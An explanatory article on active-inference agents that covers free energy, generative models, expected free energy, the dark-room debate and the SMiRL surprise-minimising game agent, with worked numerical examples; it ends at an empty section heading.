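# Active-inference agents and the specification of their generative models

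## How an agent can be built to minimise prediction error

Predictive processing is the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input, compares the prediction with the actual signal, and uses the error to correct itself. Active inference extends the theory from perception to action: the agent also acts to make its input match its predictions or preferences. Neuroscientists developed it to explain animals and people, but researchers have also used its mathematics to build simulated agents and robots. Such an agent gets its goals from probabilities in its model of the world. Someone has to choose those probabilities, and a bad choice can produce unintended behaviour.

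The theory goes back to Hermann von Helmholtz, who proposed in the 1860s that perception rests on unconscious inference, in which the brain works out the most likely cause of ambiguous data from the eyes. In the late 1990s Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard built a computational model of vision on this idea. In their scheme, known as predictive coding, higher levels of a network send predictions down, and lower levels send back only the part of the signal that the predictions missed. In *The free energy principle for action and perception* (2017), Buckley, Kim and colleagues also trace the theory through Geoffrey Hinton's "Helmholtz machines", neural networks that learned by lowering a quantity much like the free energy of physics. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, combined these ideas and extended them to action.

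An agent can reduce the error between its prediction and its input by revising the prediction, which is perception, or by changing the input, which is action. Suppose a household robot's model predicts that the living room is at 21 degrees, but its thermometer reads 17. The robot can lower its estimate to 17 or turn up the heating. Most of the mathematics below specifies the size of the error and whether the prediction or the input changes to reduce it.

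Friston's wider claim, the free energy principle, concerns all living things. To persist, an organism must stay in the states typical of its kind, as a fish must stay in water, so it can be described as avoiding states that are improbable for it. *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) separates this principle from the hypotheses about how a brain might carry it out. Neither has to be true for an engineer to build a robot that lowers free energy, because the robot does so by running code written for that purpose.

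### Surprise and free energy

In this literature, surprise is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a model gives to an observation, measured in nats. An observation with probability 0.1 has a surprise of −ln 0.1 = 2.30 nats, one with probability 0.5 has 0.69, and a certain one has zero. Buckley and colleagues prefer the word "surprisal" because the quantity has nothing to do with the feeling of surprise. It depends on the model, so the same event can have high surprise for one agent and almost none for another.

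To compute surprise exactly, an agent would have to add up the probability of the observation over every hidden state that could have caused it. A hidden state is a feature of the world that the agent cannot observe directly and has to infer. The number of terms in this sum can grow exponentially with the size of the model, so the agent works with an upper bound instead, the variational free energy F. Let o stand for the observation, s for the hidden state, and P(o, s) for the generative model, which gives a probability to every combination of the two. Let Q(s) stand for the agent's current belief. "Belief" means only a probability distribution over the states. Then

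F = Σ Q(s) ln ( Q(s) / P(o, s) )

F = Σ Q(s) ln ( Q(s) / P(s | o) ) − ln P(o)

The second line follows from the first because P(o, s) equals P(s | o) times P(o). The sum in the second line is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is never negative. The remaining term, −ln P(o), is the surprise. F is therefore never less than the surprise, and equals it when Q is the posterior, the belief that Bayes' rule gives after the observation.

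A small example illustrates the bound. A robot listens for a doorbell. Its model assigns a probability of 0.1 to a visitor being outside, 0.91 to the bell ringing if a visitor is there, and 0.01 to a fault ringing the bell if no one is. The probability of a ring is then 0.1 × 0.91 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.1, so its surprise is 2.30 nats. If the robot leaves its belief in a visitor at 0.1 after the ring, its free energy is 4.15 nats. If it raises the belief to 0.91, as Bayes' rule prescribes, its free energy drops to 2.30 nats, equal to the surprise.

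Better beliefs bring the bound closer to the surprise but don't reduce the surprise itself. To do that, the agent needs a different model or a different observation. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (2026) accordingly lists three things an agent can change: its beliefs (perception), the parameters of its model (learning) and the world (action). A longstanding objection to the theory is that an agent that only minimised surprise might do best to find a dark, silent room and stay there.

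### The generative model in discrete form

The robot's numbers for visitors and bells make up a tiny generative model. The street, the visitors and the wiring of the bell make up the generative process, the real environment that produces the observations. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) describes both as partially observable Markov decision processes, which consist of states, observations and actions, with one rule for how actions change the state and another for how states produce observations. The model need not match the process. Da Costa and colleagues note that an agent may reason about hidden states that do not exist in the external world.

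In *Active inference*, Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) give a model small enough to set out in full. They adapted FrozenLake, a standard test environment, to a grid of nine squares. The agent starts on square 1 and has to find a frisbee, which is on either square 6 or square 8. The other square is a hole in the ice. The agent can observe its position, but it cannot observe which of the two arrangements, or contexts, it is in until it steps on square 6 or square 8 and receives a score.

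| Part of the model | What it holds | In the frozen lake | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | The situations that the model distinguishes | 9 squares × 2 contexts = 18 states | Designer |
| A, the likelihood | Probability of each observation, given the state | Position readings match the square; the score depends on square and context | Designer, data or both |
| B, the transitions | Probability of the next state, given the present state and the action | "Right" leads from square 4 to square 5; no action leads out of 6 or 8 | Designer, data or both |
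| C, the preferences | Probabilities over observations or states that the agent is to bring about | Log-preference of 4 nats for a positive score, −4 for a negative one | Designer, in most agents |
| D, the initial beliefs | Probability of each state at the start | Certainty about square 1; even odds on the context | Designer at first, then the previous episode |
| E, the prior over policies | Probability of each plan before the agent scores it | No separate term | Designer; simpler models omit it |

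The agent can learn A and B from data by counting. For each state, it keeps a tally of the observations that occurred with it, and at the end of a trial it adds to the tallies in proportion to its belief about which state it was in. (The tallies are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes uncertainty about a set of probabilities.) Suppose a state can produce two observations and both tallies start at 1. Each observation then has a probability of 0.5, and seeing the first one eight times raises its probability to 0.9. If both tallies start at 100, the same eight sightings raise it only to 0.52. So a designer who lets the agent learn a table still decides how much data it takes to change it. Sajid and colleagues started the tallies at 100, which in effect made the rules of the lake known from the outset. Da Costa and colleagues caution that the tallies can only grow, so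 the agent becomes ever more confident, which is fine only as long as the environment stays much the same.

Da Costa and colleagues liken preferences to what an animal is born with, such as a body temperature near 37 degrees, and fix them so that experience cannot revise them. Otherwise, an animal that had been cold for long enough would come to expect cold and stop trying to get warm. For artificial agents, Torresan and colleagues state that the designer generally has to specify the preferences, C, in advance, because active-inference agents usually cannot learn what they should do. Some agents are exceptions and come to prefer the observations they have grown used to. Torresan and colleagues also note that how to specify preferences has received "hardly any attention" in the literature, even though preferences define the agent's goal.

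The designer also chooses the list of hidden states, which limits what the agent can infer. An agent whose model had only one context could not infer that the frisbee had moved, whatever it observed. Structure learning, which uses data to determine a model's variables and connections, would loosen this limit. It was still an open area of research when Da Costa and colleagues surveyed it in 2020.

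### The continuous version

Temperatures and joint angles do not come in short lists. For these, designers use a continuous version of the model, in which equations with Gaussian noise take the place of tables. In the simplest one that Buckley and colleagues describe, the observation o equals some function g of the hidden state plus noise, and the hidden state equals a fixed expected value η plus noise. With μ for the agent's best estimate of the state, the free energy reduces, apart from constants, to

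F = ½ Π₁ (o − g(μ))² + ½ Π₂ (μ − η)²

The first bracket is the sensory prediction error. The second is the distance between the estimate and the prior expectation. The precisions Π₁ and Π₂ are inverse variances that set how much weight each error gets.

In the living room example, the reading is 17, the expectation is 21, and the thermometer reports the temperature directly, so g(μ) = μ. If the sensor and the expectation have equal precision, the estimate that minimises F is 19. If the designer gives the sensor three times the precision of the expectation, the estimate is 18, and with the ratio reversed it is 20. These precisions are assumptions in the model. The real thermometer may be far more or less precise than the designer assumed, but the agent will still weight its readings by the assumed precision.

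The agent finds its estimate, μ, by adjusting it in small steps that lower F. It adjusts its action in the same way. An action cannot change the expectation, η, and does not directly change μ. It can only change the reading, so the agent turns on the heating to bring the reading up to the estimate. As the room warms, the estimate also rises towards the expectation, and the system settles only when the reading, estimate and expectation are all 21. The expectation of 21 therefore acts as a set-point, since the formula is the same whether 21 is a forecast or a goal.

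Buckley and colleagues use this in a simulated agent that lives on a line with a heat source at the origin. The agent senses the local temperature and its rate of change, and it controls its own velocity. In the generative process, the agent stays where it is unless it acts, but its generative model deliberately makes the false assumption that its temperature drifts towards a desired value by itself. Because this drift does not occur, prediction errors arise. The agent can remove them only by moving to where the temperature is right, whereas with a correct model of the line it would have no reason to move.

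In this version, the designer writes g and the expected value or drift, and usually the precisions too, while the sensors supply the readings. The agent also needs a description of how its actions change those readings, which a robot's designer supplies as well. Buckley and colleagues describe how a brain could learn the parameters and variances by further downhill steps, so the designer need not set all of these, but someone still has to choose the equations in which they appear.

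### Scoring plans

Downhill steps are enough for a thermostat. They are less use when the way to a goal leads through something worse, and the free energy defined so far applies only to observations that have already arrived. Discrete agents therefore score each policy by its expected free energy, G. A policy in active inference is a sequence of actions under consideration, such as "right, down, down". Waldeck (2026), in *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing*, gives a compact statement of the score, which for every future step comes to

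G = risk + ambiguity − information gain about the parameters

and the agent favours policies with a low total.

Risk is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outcomes predicted under the policy and the preference distribution C. Suppose C gives a probability of 0.9 to the goal and 0.1 to being anywhere else. The risk is then 1.03 nats for a policy that reaches the goal with probability 0.3, but only 0.04 nats for one that reaches it with probability 0.8. Ambiguity is the uncertainty about what the agent will observe in the states it expects to reach. A dark corridor has high ambiguity, and Da Costa and colleagues give the example of switching on a light to reduce it.

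The last term measures how much the agent expects the policy to change its beliefs about A and B, and it is zero if both tables are fixed. Because of the minus sign, an agent that is still learning has a reason to try actions whose outcomes it does not know. Waldeck tested the effect in two grid worlds where only a planner that explored its own model could find the safe route. The agent with the information-gain terms reached the goal in every episode, while comparable planners stopped improving or took the risky route. Removing terms one at a time showed that the difference came from information gain.

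An agent's curiosity about the hidden state, as opposed to the tables, needs no separate term in G when C ranges over observations. Risk plus ambiguity then equals minus the expected log-preference of the outcomes, minus the expected information about the state. This is why G is often described as the sum of a pragmatic part, for reaching goals, and an epistemic part, for finding things out.

G follows less strictly from the definition of free energy than the bound on surprise does. Sajid and colleagues argue that a free-energy-minimising agent should expect itself to choose policies with low expected free energy (G), but they grant that this leaves open how to construct G. Other formulas are plausible, and at least one of them yields agents that do not seek information. They keep the usual formula because it produces curious agents, so the people who wrote the formula partly decide how an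 agent balances exploring against pursuing a goal.

### One cycle of perceiving, planning and acting

On the frozen lake, the first cycle begins when the agent receives the reading "square 1". The agent looks up in A how probable this reading is in each hidden state and combines that with the initial beliefs in D to find the belief that minimises variational free energy. It now believes that it is on square 1 and that the two contexts are still equally probable.

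Next, the agent evaluates each policy. It uses B to predict the states that would follow, uses A to predict the position readings and scores those states would produce, and compares these predictions with C. Summing the results over the steps gives the policy's G. The agent then converts the G values into probabilities with a softmax function, under which a policy whose G is one nat lower becomes 2.72 times as probable. Fuller versions also factor in E and how well each policy accounts for the observations so far. One common rule for choosing an action is to add up, for each possible next action, the probabilities of all policies that specify it, and to perform the action with the highest total. The environment then returns a new reading, and the agent repeats the process. From the second step on, the prediction from B replaces D.

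In the first episode, the routes to squares 6 and 8 look equally good. Suppose the agent ends on square 6 and receives a positive score. According to A, this is possible only if the frisbee is there, so the agent's belief in that context jumps close to 1. Sajid and colleagues carry this belief over into D for the next episode, where routes to square 6 now have a much lower risk than routes to square 8. A and B have not changed. The agent has revised its belief within a model that already contained both possibilities, and it can do so again just as quickly if the frisbee moves back to square 8.

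Planning takes the most computation. In a similar grid of nine squares, Torresan and colleagues had their agents plan four steps ahead with four possible actions at each step, which made 256 policies, six of which led to the goal. Planning ten steps ahead would make more than a million. Sajid and colleagues discard any policy whose probability is at most 1/128 of the best policy's. This helps with small problems, but the number of policies still grows exponentially with the number of steps.

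### The contrast with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, the more familiar way to build an agent that acts, trains the agent to maximise a numerical reward. Some reinforcement-learning agents also learn a model of the world, but either way the reward is a separate signal from the environment. (Reinforcement learning also uses "policy" differently, to mean a rule that maps situations to actions.) An active-inference agent has no separate reward signal. Sajid and colleagues treat a reward as one more observation, which the agent may or may not prefer, and the preference as a property of the agent. Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein (2024) make the same distinction in *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction*, tying rewards to outcomes and counting preferences among an agent's beliefs.

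Sajid and colleagues concede that the distinction between rewards and preferences is in one sense false, since one can read a reward function as the logarithm of a preference distribution. Waldeck converts rewards into preferences this way. The agents still use these numbers differently, because a reward-maximiser spends as much time as it can in the best state, whereas risk measures how far a policy's predicted outcomes are from the whole preference distribution. If that distribution, C, gives the goal a probability of 0.9, a policy certain to reach the goal has a risk of 0.11 nats, and one that reaches it nine times in ten has none.

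Where an agent's goal is stored matters to anyone specifying the agent, because it determines whether correcting the world model can also change the goal. In a reinforcement-learning agent, the reward function is separate, so an engineer can correct the world model without changing it. In an active-inference agent, goals and descriptions of the world are probabilities in a single model, and in the continuous version the same number can serve as both.

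Reward functions are hard to write, and an agent with a poor one can learn poor behaviour. Sajid and colleagues argue that active inference bypasses this problem by replacing the reward with prior beliefs about preferred outcomes. Their argument is hard to accept when a designer fills in C by hand, because the designer still has to choose the right outcomes and how strongly the agent should prefer each one. The argument is stronger for agents that learn their own preferences, though an agent that comes to prefer whatever it has experienced may well end up preferring something its designer did not want.

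Errors in other parts of the model besides C can also mislead the agent. A mistaken entry in B can make a useless plan look like the way to the goal, and a badly set precision can make an agent give its expectations too much weight relative to its sensory data. Murray-Smith and colleagues call the forward model, which predicts future states and the observations they would produce, generally the hardest part to implement, and they list eliciting and checking preferences among the field's unsolved problems. Even a goal that everyone agrees on can be encoded badly. Torresan and colleagues wrote the same destination into C in four different ways, and the resulting agents differed in how reliably they reached it and how much they learned about the grid.

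## The dark room: what an agent does when only surprise counts

An agent in a dark, silent room where nothing ever changes could predict everything it sensed, so if its only aim were to avoid surprise, it would have no reason to leave. People and animals do not live like this, so critics of Friston's free energy principle have long asked how it could describe them. They call this the dark-room problem. It also matters to anyone who builds an artificial agent on the principle, because a household robot could avoid surprise by staying in a cupboard instead of doing its work.

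Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009) answer the dark-room objection in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, where they report that friends and colleagues invariably raise it when they first hear the argument. They reply that heading for a dark room is a nice description of going to bed, but that nobody can stay there, because dehydration or low blood sugar soon brings new surprises. This reply assumes that thirst is surprising, which depends on the agent's model.

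### The two rooms in numbers

In the dark room, the agent gets the same observation at every step with probability 1, so the surprise is zero. In a lit room, four observations are equally likely, and each has a surprise of −ln 0.25 = 1.39 nats. Over a hundred steps, the agent accumulates 139 nats of surprise in the lit room and none in the dark room.

This calculation sets the probability of each observation to how often it occurs in each room. If the agent instead uses the same model in both rooms, and that model gives darkness a probability of 0.01 and splits the other 0.99 evenly over the four lit observations, its surprise is −ln 0.01 = 4.61 nats per step in the dark room and 1.40 in the lit room, so it leaves the dark room.

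| Probability of darkness | Cost per step in the dark | Cost per step in the light | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequencies within each room | 0 | 1.39 | Stays in the dark |
| 0.01 in the agent's model | 4.61 | 1.40 | Leaves |
| 0.20 in the agent's model | 1.61 | 1.61 | Either |
| 0.99 in the agent's model | 0.01 | 5.99 | Stays in the dark |

The agent leaves the dark room when the value is below 0.2 and stays when it is above. The instruction to minimise surprise doesn't set this threshold, so it must come from evolution, learning or a designer.

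### Surprise measured against a model

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) presents its argument as a conversation in which Thornton speaks as an information theorist, Friston as a physicist and Clark as a philosopher.

Thornton opens with a dilemma for the claim that agents reduce surprise. If agents may adopt any interpretation they like, the claim is true by definition. A spectator who has come for football and finds the players running round the edge of the pitch can decide that this must be an athletics meeting and stop being surprised. If agents have no interpretation and go by the raw frequencies of their input, as in the first row of the table, they should walk into the nearest dark room and never move again.

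Friston answers that the dark room minimises the entropy of the input, H(o), which depends only on how varied the input is, whereas the free energy principle concerns average surprise given a model m, H(o | m). For the two rooms this is −Σ p(o) ln P(o | m), where p(o) is how often an observation occurs and P(o | m) is the probability that the model gives it. Troglophiles, which evolved to live in caves, have models on which darkness is unsurprising. An animal that evolved to expect a rich and changing environment will find the dark room surprising and leave. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) therefore treats the problem as a misunderstanding of the word "surprise".

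Clark agrees that this explains why people leave the dark room, but worries that the account is a little too accommodating, since it fits a vast range of creatures and ways of life. Thornton illustrates this concern with four imaginary robot cameramen, or "cambots", at a football ground. All four minimise surprise and see a pink blob in the corner of their picture, but they assign probabilities to pixels differently. MIN1 assumes that pixels come from light falling on solid objects, and it crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's outline. MIN2 takes its probabilities from the picture itself, finds blobs quite normal and does nothing. MIN3 expects texture, so it wanders about until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. MIN4 has knowledge of football and the world at large, so it recognises the blob as a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

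Friston replies that only one model will have the lowest average free energy in a given environment, and that evolution, or a designer of cambots, would select it. This criterion can lead back to the dark room. The agent in the last row of the table sits in darkness with a surprise of 0.01 nats a step, while the agent in the second row averages 1.40 in the light, so selection for low surprise alone would favour the one that sits still. For animals, Friston answers that a dark-room agent can exist only where a body can survive indefinitely in the dark. Most bodies would starve there, but a cambot plugged into the mains would not. It would be a bad cambot because it filmed no football, but that is the designer's standard and is unrelated to surprise. Clark similarly argues that someone has to assume a job and a time span before any one model can count as the best. Friston holds that the only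 job is to keep free energy low over time.

Clark asks whether "reduce surprise and live longer" is a kind of tautology, and Friston answers "Yes and no". It is a truism that agents which frequent unsurprising states are often in those states. Friston claims that the bound on surprise explains how agents stay in them, since an agent can lower free energy only by inferring the causes of its input. Thornton doubts that a particular way of bounding surprise can matter here, and hopes that working computer models will eventually settle the question.

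### A car that expects to reach the hilltop

The 2009 paper in which Friston and colleagues mention the dark room already contained a working model of an agent that leaves a place where nothing happens. They simulated the mountain-car problem, a standard test in reinforcement learning. A car rests at the bottom of a valley and has to park high on the hill to its right. Its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so the car must first move away from its goal, backing up the opposite slope to gain momentum.

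The agent got no reward. The researchers first specified where the car should end up, as a bell-shaped probability distribution centred on the parking place. They then built a training world with an extra force that depended on the car's position and speed, and tuned it until a car left to itself would spend its time roughly where the distribution put it. Every path there ended at the parking place, including paths that first went the other way.

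Next, for 16 trials, the researchers switched off the agent's actions and pushed the car with random forces while the agent learned the car's equations of motion from slightly noisy readings of position and speed. It arrived at roughly the values the researchers had used to build the training world, which meant it now expected the landscape to carry the car to the parking place.

For the test, the researchers removed the extra force, stopped the learning and let the agent act. The landscape alone no longer moved the car as the agent expected. The agent's model had no term for its own actions, so the agent could not plan a route. It pushed the car in whatever direction reduced the difference between the movement it expected and the movement it sensed. The car backed away from the goal, gathered speed and climbed the hill, and a small continuing force kept it from sliding down again. A simulated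 wind barely altered the path, because the agent did not expect wind and its actions cancelled the effect.

The behaviour depended on how precise the learned expectations were. As the researchers lowered that precision, the car first rocked back and forth until it had more momentum than it needed. With less precision it wavered at the bottom of the valley, and eventually it stopped working against gravity. The living-room thermostat from the previous section would fail similarly if its designer put too little weight on the expected 21 degrees, because it would have little error to act on.

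The valley floor is the car's equivalent of a dark room, and the agent leaves it because the researchers led it to expect to be somewhere else. Friston and colleagues concede that one could say "we have done all the hard work in creating a controlled environment". They answer that the agent never has to optimise a policy, and that the desired states are in the researchers' minds, not the agent's. They had also given the agent the correct form of the equations, so it only had to learn the parameters. In *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* (2011), a later version of the agent needed no training world and found the goal almost immediately, but only after someone had supplied a cost function.

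Another simulation from 2009 shows the same thing without a goal. Friston and colleagues gave an agent the expectation that it would move along a Lorenz attractor, a looping path from chaos theory. In the agent's environment, anything left alone came to rest. But the expectation had a standard deviation of only 0.00034, so the agent drove itself round the loops to match it. It would presumably have followed another path just as closely if it had been given that expectation instead.

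Both agents move because their models of the world are wrong. Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, used an agent-based model to study the problem, and defined the dark room as the state an agent would occupy if it only minimised its weighted sum of prediction errors. They attribute the paradox mainly to a long-standing belief, typical of traditional computational theories of cognition, that agents should encode accurate models of the world. An agent with an accurate model of a dark room predicts darkness, observes darkness and has no error left to act on. Baltieri and Buckley (2017), in *An active inference implementation of phototaxis*, had already simulated a light-seeking agent that behaved adaptively with a simple model bearing little resemblance to its environment.

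The diagnosis fits the car well, because the car's model was accurate for the training world but wrong about the test world, and the goal was encoded in the part that was wrong. The diagnosis is less helpful for choosing a model, because a model can be inaccurate in countless ways, and few of them would make a car climb a hill.

### Hunger, curiosity and self-prediction

*The Problems with Prediction* (2017) describes the dark-room problem as a cluster of related concerns. In 2020, Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone, psychologists at Johns Hopkins University, brought several of these concerns back into psychology with *The Dark Room Problem*. They criticized the ambition to explain all of mental life by the reduction of prediction error.

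They begin with the obvious reply that a person in the room would get hungry, and point out that this hunger is highly predictable. They quote the philosopher Colin Klein, who could predict its course with his eyes closed: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". The early reply about dehydration therefore works only if the agent's model gives thirst a low probability and keeps that probability low as the thirst grows.

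Sun and Firestone consider Friston's reply the most ingenious. He argues that people predict things about themselves, including that they do not linger in dark rooms. Sun and Firestone grant that this gets the agent out of the room, but they worry that if people also dance because they predict that they will not stay still, and give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds, then no behaviour could count against the theory. They compare this with a dispute from the 1950s between the psychologist B. F. Skinner and the linguist Noam Chomsky. Skinner explained behaviour by reinforcement, and where nobody was handing out rewards, as when people talk to themselves, he said that they reinforced themselves. Chomsky objected that this was either false or trivially true, and Sun and Firestone see the same two possibilities for self-prediction.

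If an agent only minimizes surprise, it is also unclear why it should drink when thirsty. Drinking would remove the error between its predicted and actual states, but so would predicting that it will stay thirsty. Making some predictions unrevisable could rule out that prediction, but people do revise their predictions about drinking when the water is unsafe or when they are fasting.

An artificial agent that revises its preferences can stop avoiding the dark room. Suppose the agent that gives darkness a probability of 0.01 learns by counting, starting with 1 tally for darkness and 24.75 for each lit observation. After 24 steps locked in the dark room, it has 25 tallies for darkness. A step in the dark then carries a surprise of 1.60 nats and a step in the light 1.61, so the agent has no reason to leave when the door opens. Fixed preferences, which Da Costa and colleagues recommend, prevent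 this, but they also prevent the agent from doing what the fasting person does.

Two replies appeared in the same journal. The first, *Curious Inferences* by Seth, Millidge and colleagues, argues that an agent must minimise free energy over the long term and therefore has to score its plans by expected free energy. The information-gain term in that score makes the agent accept more prediction error now to reduce it later, so the agent leaves the room out of curiosity.

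Curiosity draws an agent out of the dark only while there is enough to learn. Suppose that an agent's preference distribution gives darkness a probability of 0.3 and each of four lit observations 0.175. A step in the dark then carries 1.20 nats of surprise and a step in the light 1.74, so an agent without curiosity stays in the dark. Now suppose that there are two equally likely kinds of lit room, each producing a different two of the four observations, so that one look reveals which kind it is. That look yields ln 2 = 0.69 nats of information. Subtracting this from the surprise lowers the score for the light to 1.05, and a curious agent goes out. After the look there is nothing more to learn, so the score returns to 1.74 and the agent goes back to the dark.

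In their rejoinder of the same year, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone similarly object that people replay favourite songs and reread poems they know well, and that a terminally ill patient may still take the trip of a lifetime. They also complain that Seth and colleagues never specify how long the long term is. This complaint has force when applied to people but less when applied to a program, because the designer of an active-inference agent has to state how many steps ahead it plans.

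Seth and colleagues add that the information-seeking terms arise naturally from the mathematics, without having to be added separately. That is less certain, given the rival formulas that Sajid and colleagues allowed for. Seth and colleagues accept that there are several candidates and propose to tell them apart by experiment.

The second reply defends self-prediction directly. In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark argue that useful models have to be biased towards good outcomes. An animal's body keeps expecting adequate blood sugar throughout a famine, and this mistaken expectation sends the animal out to forage. Precision determines which expectations lead to action. Some bodily expectations are very precise from birth, while others gain precision through habit or from parents and peers. In a hunger striker, a social expectation has temporarily become more precise than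 the bodily one. The model also contains expectations about whether to act on an error or revise the expectation. A child who thinks she is a maths whiz and then finds she is not very good at maths will lower that expectation, which then stops working as a goal and becomes an ordinary belief.

Sun and Firestone answer with a "Homeostatic Room", which has a drip with the right balance of electrolytes, a thermostat and whatever else the body needs. Every bodily expectation comes true there, yet few people would stay. Van de Cruys and colleagues can say that people also make optimistic predictions, such as seeing friends and hiking in the mountains. Sun and Firestone reply that calling a prediction optimistic means it matches what the person wants, so an ascetic's optimistic prediction would be a day of solitary meditation. They object that this brings back wants, which the theory was supposed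 to do without.

Sun and Firestone's other argument concerns predictions that people hope will fail. Someone who expects to drink too much on a night out may ask friends to keep watch. If predictions fulfilled themselves, the forecast should make the person drink more, and the friends should help it come true. Whether an artificial agent has this defect depends on how its designer stores the goal. In the simplest continuous version, a single number is both forecast and goal, so a thermostat with a prediction of 12 degrees would cool the room to 12. The discrete agent on the frozen lake has a separate table of what it is to bring about, so it can forecast that a route ends in the hole and take another. That table is hard to distinguish from a table of desires. This is fine for engineering, but it supports Sun and Firestone's claim that desires have returned under another name.

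### Whether a free choice of prior explains anything

Steven Byrnes makes the triviality charge most bluntly in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023). Byrnes accepts the falsifiable claim that the human cortex has a generative model and corrects it by its errors, but objects to the principle as a theory of the whole brain. Byrnes calls it an unfalsifiable tautology and notes that its proponents widely agree. Anything that follows from it also follows from its premises, which amount to little more than that an organism keeps itself intact, so nobody needs to mention the principle.

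The free energy principle may be useful even though it is a tautology. Byrnes points to Noether's theorem, which derives a conserved quantity from every symmetry in the laws of physics. The theorem is also pure mathematics, but physicists who tried to do without it would keep running into it. Byrnes uses a thermostat to test whether the free energy principle helps in the same way. Someone who thinks of the thermostat as feedback control can easily work out what happens if its spring is sticky, or if two thermostats must both call for heat before the heater starts. Byrnes bets that this would be hard for someone who thinks of the thermostat as predicting a constant temperature and making the prediction come true.

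Byrnes also objects that an observation shows what a wrong prediction should have been, but nothing shows which action would have been better after a poor one. Byrnes concludes that agents need different algorithms for the two kinds of learning, even if one equation covers both. The mountain car doesn't refute this, because it never had to learn how its actions affected its readings. In December 2024 Byrnes added that people can want something without expecting it, or the reverse, which is close to Sun and Firestone's point about the night out.

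*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023) goes through Byrnes's essay section by section and finds some of the arguments valid but none both valid and strong. The reply's author thinks active inference is doomed as a general theory of agency, but only in the way that Newtonian mechanics, which engineers still use, is doomed.

Seth and colleagues concede half of the charge. They write that the free energy principle is "a framework, not a testable hypothesis", and that its value lies in the testable models people derive from it, such as models of how eye movements gather information. They admit that the approach may not explain the details of riding rollercoasters or reading poetry. Van de Cruys and colleagues make the bolder claim that once a researcher has specified an organism, its niche and its initial expectations, everything else must follow from minimising long-term prediction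 error, including how the organism will act.

Sun and Firestone find the appeal to a framework "a little too clever". Reinforcement was never a falsifiable hypothesis either, but the thesis that it explains everything about people turned out to be false. One can still ask which mental phenomena a framework helps explain.

If a researcher sets the probability of darkness at 0.01 after watching an agent leave the dark room, the model explains nothing, since 0.99 would have accounted equally well for an agent that stayed. If the researcher sets it at 0.01 beforehand, from other evidence, the model predicts that the agent will leave, and an agent that stays refutes the model. Neither case refutes the principle. The framework answer is therefore correct, but it means that a successful prediction mostly supports the particular model and the evidence used to set its probabilities, and gives very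 little support to the principle.

Even a model that passes such a test may have the wrong mechanism. Klein (2020) argues in *Predictive Processing* that describing a phenomenon with mathematical precision does not show how the brain produces it. Klein also doubts that a system that passes only errors upwards could work fast enough. Suppose someone opens the front door and sees an elephant. If the error signal carries a single bit, the brain needs many rounds of guessing to arrive at "elephant". If the signal carries enough information to identify the elephant at once, it already contains a full description of the elephant, so sending an error has no advantage over sending the description itself.

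Engineers can welcome the freedom that troubles psychologists, because they wrote the code and so don't have to worry about hidden mechanisms, and a suitable prior can produce almost any movement. But minimising surprise does not reveal a bad prior. If a designer mistakenly sets a robot's prior for darkness to 0.3 instead of 0.03, the robot will sit in the cupboard and still do well by its own measure. Agents that maximise an internal reward can get stuck in a similar way. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) identifies an agent's dark room as the state that gives it the most reward, and uses the example of a machine that receives high rewards for cleaning dirty clothes. Such a machine could have reason to keep washing long after people had enough clean clothes.

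## A game player rewarded for familiar states

The dark-room debate was mostly about imaginary agents whose only goal is to minimize surprise. In *SMiRL* (2019), short for "surprise minimizing reinforcement learning", Berseth, Geng and colleagues built a real one and had it play Tetris and Doom. They took the idea from Friston, but they did not expect the agent to sit still. They argued that in realistic surroundings, weather, accidents and other agents keep producing novelty, so an agent has to work to keep things predictable. Their example is a robot that builds a shelter. The robot sees unfamiliar things while building, but conditions indoors then vary much less than those outside.

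SMiRL is a reinforcement-learning agent whose reward comes from its own statistics, not from the game's score. Its only model is a density, p_θ, which assigns a probability to every state of the game. The parameters θ summarise the states the agent has seen in the current episode. The agent has no preference distribution and does not compute expected free energy.

### The reward, step by step

Each step of an episode runs as follows:

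1. The policy picks an action, given the current state, the parameters θ and the number of steps so far.
2. The game moves to a new state.
3. The agent receives the reward ln p_θ(new state), which is the surprise of that state with its sign reversed.
4. The agent adds the state to its record of the episode and refits θ to the whole record.

The agent starts a fresh record for each episode. After a batch of episodes, a standard learning algorithm adjusts the policy.

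The policy needs to see θ because the same state earns different rewards as θ changes. Seeing θ also lets the agent learn that an action can increase later rewards by making future states more familiar. Over an episode, the expected total surprise is an upper bound on the summed entropy of the states the policy visits, and it equals that sum when the density is accurate.

In Tetris, the density has a separate Bernoulli probability for each cell of the board. The probability θᵢ is the fraction of recorded states in which cell i held a block. With sᵢ equal to 1 for a full cell and 0 for an empty one, the reward is

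r = Σ [ sᵢ ln θᵢ + (1 − sᵢ) ln(1 − θᵢ) ]

Suppose a board has only three cells, stacked in a column. In the ten states so far, the bottom cell was full eight times, the middle cell five times and the top cell once.

| Next board | Bottom | Middle | Top | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the bottom cell full | ln 0.8 | ln 0.5 | ln 0.9 | −1.02 |
| All cells empty | ln 0.2 | ln 0.5 | ln 0.9 | −2.41 |
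| All cells full | ln 0.8 | ln 0.5 | ln 0.1 | −3.22 |

The agent earns the most reward by keeping the column low. A board with a single block at the bottom earns more than an empty one because it is more familiar. If that board occurs, the refitted probabilities are 9/11, 5/11 and 1/11, and it would then earn −0.90. But a full column also becomes more familiar after it occurs, and its reward rises from −3.22 to −2.51. The density does not mark either board as better, so either can become familiar to the agent.

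### What the agent learned to do

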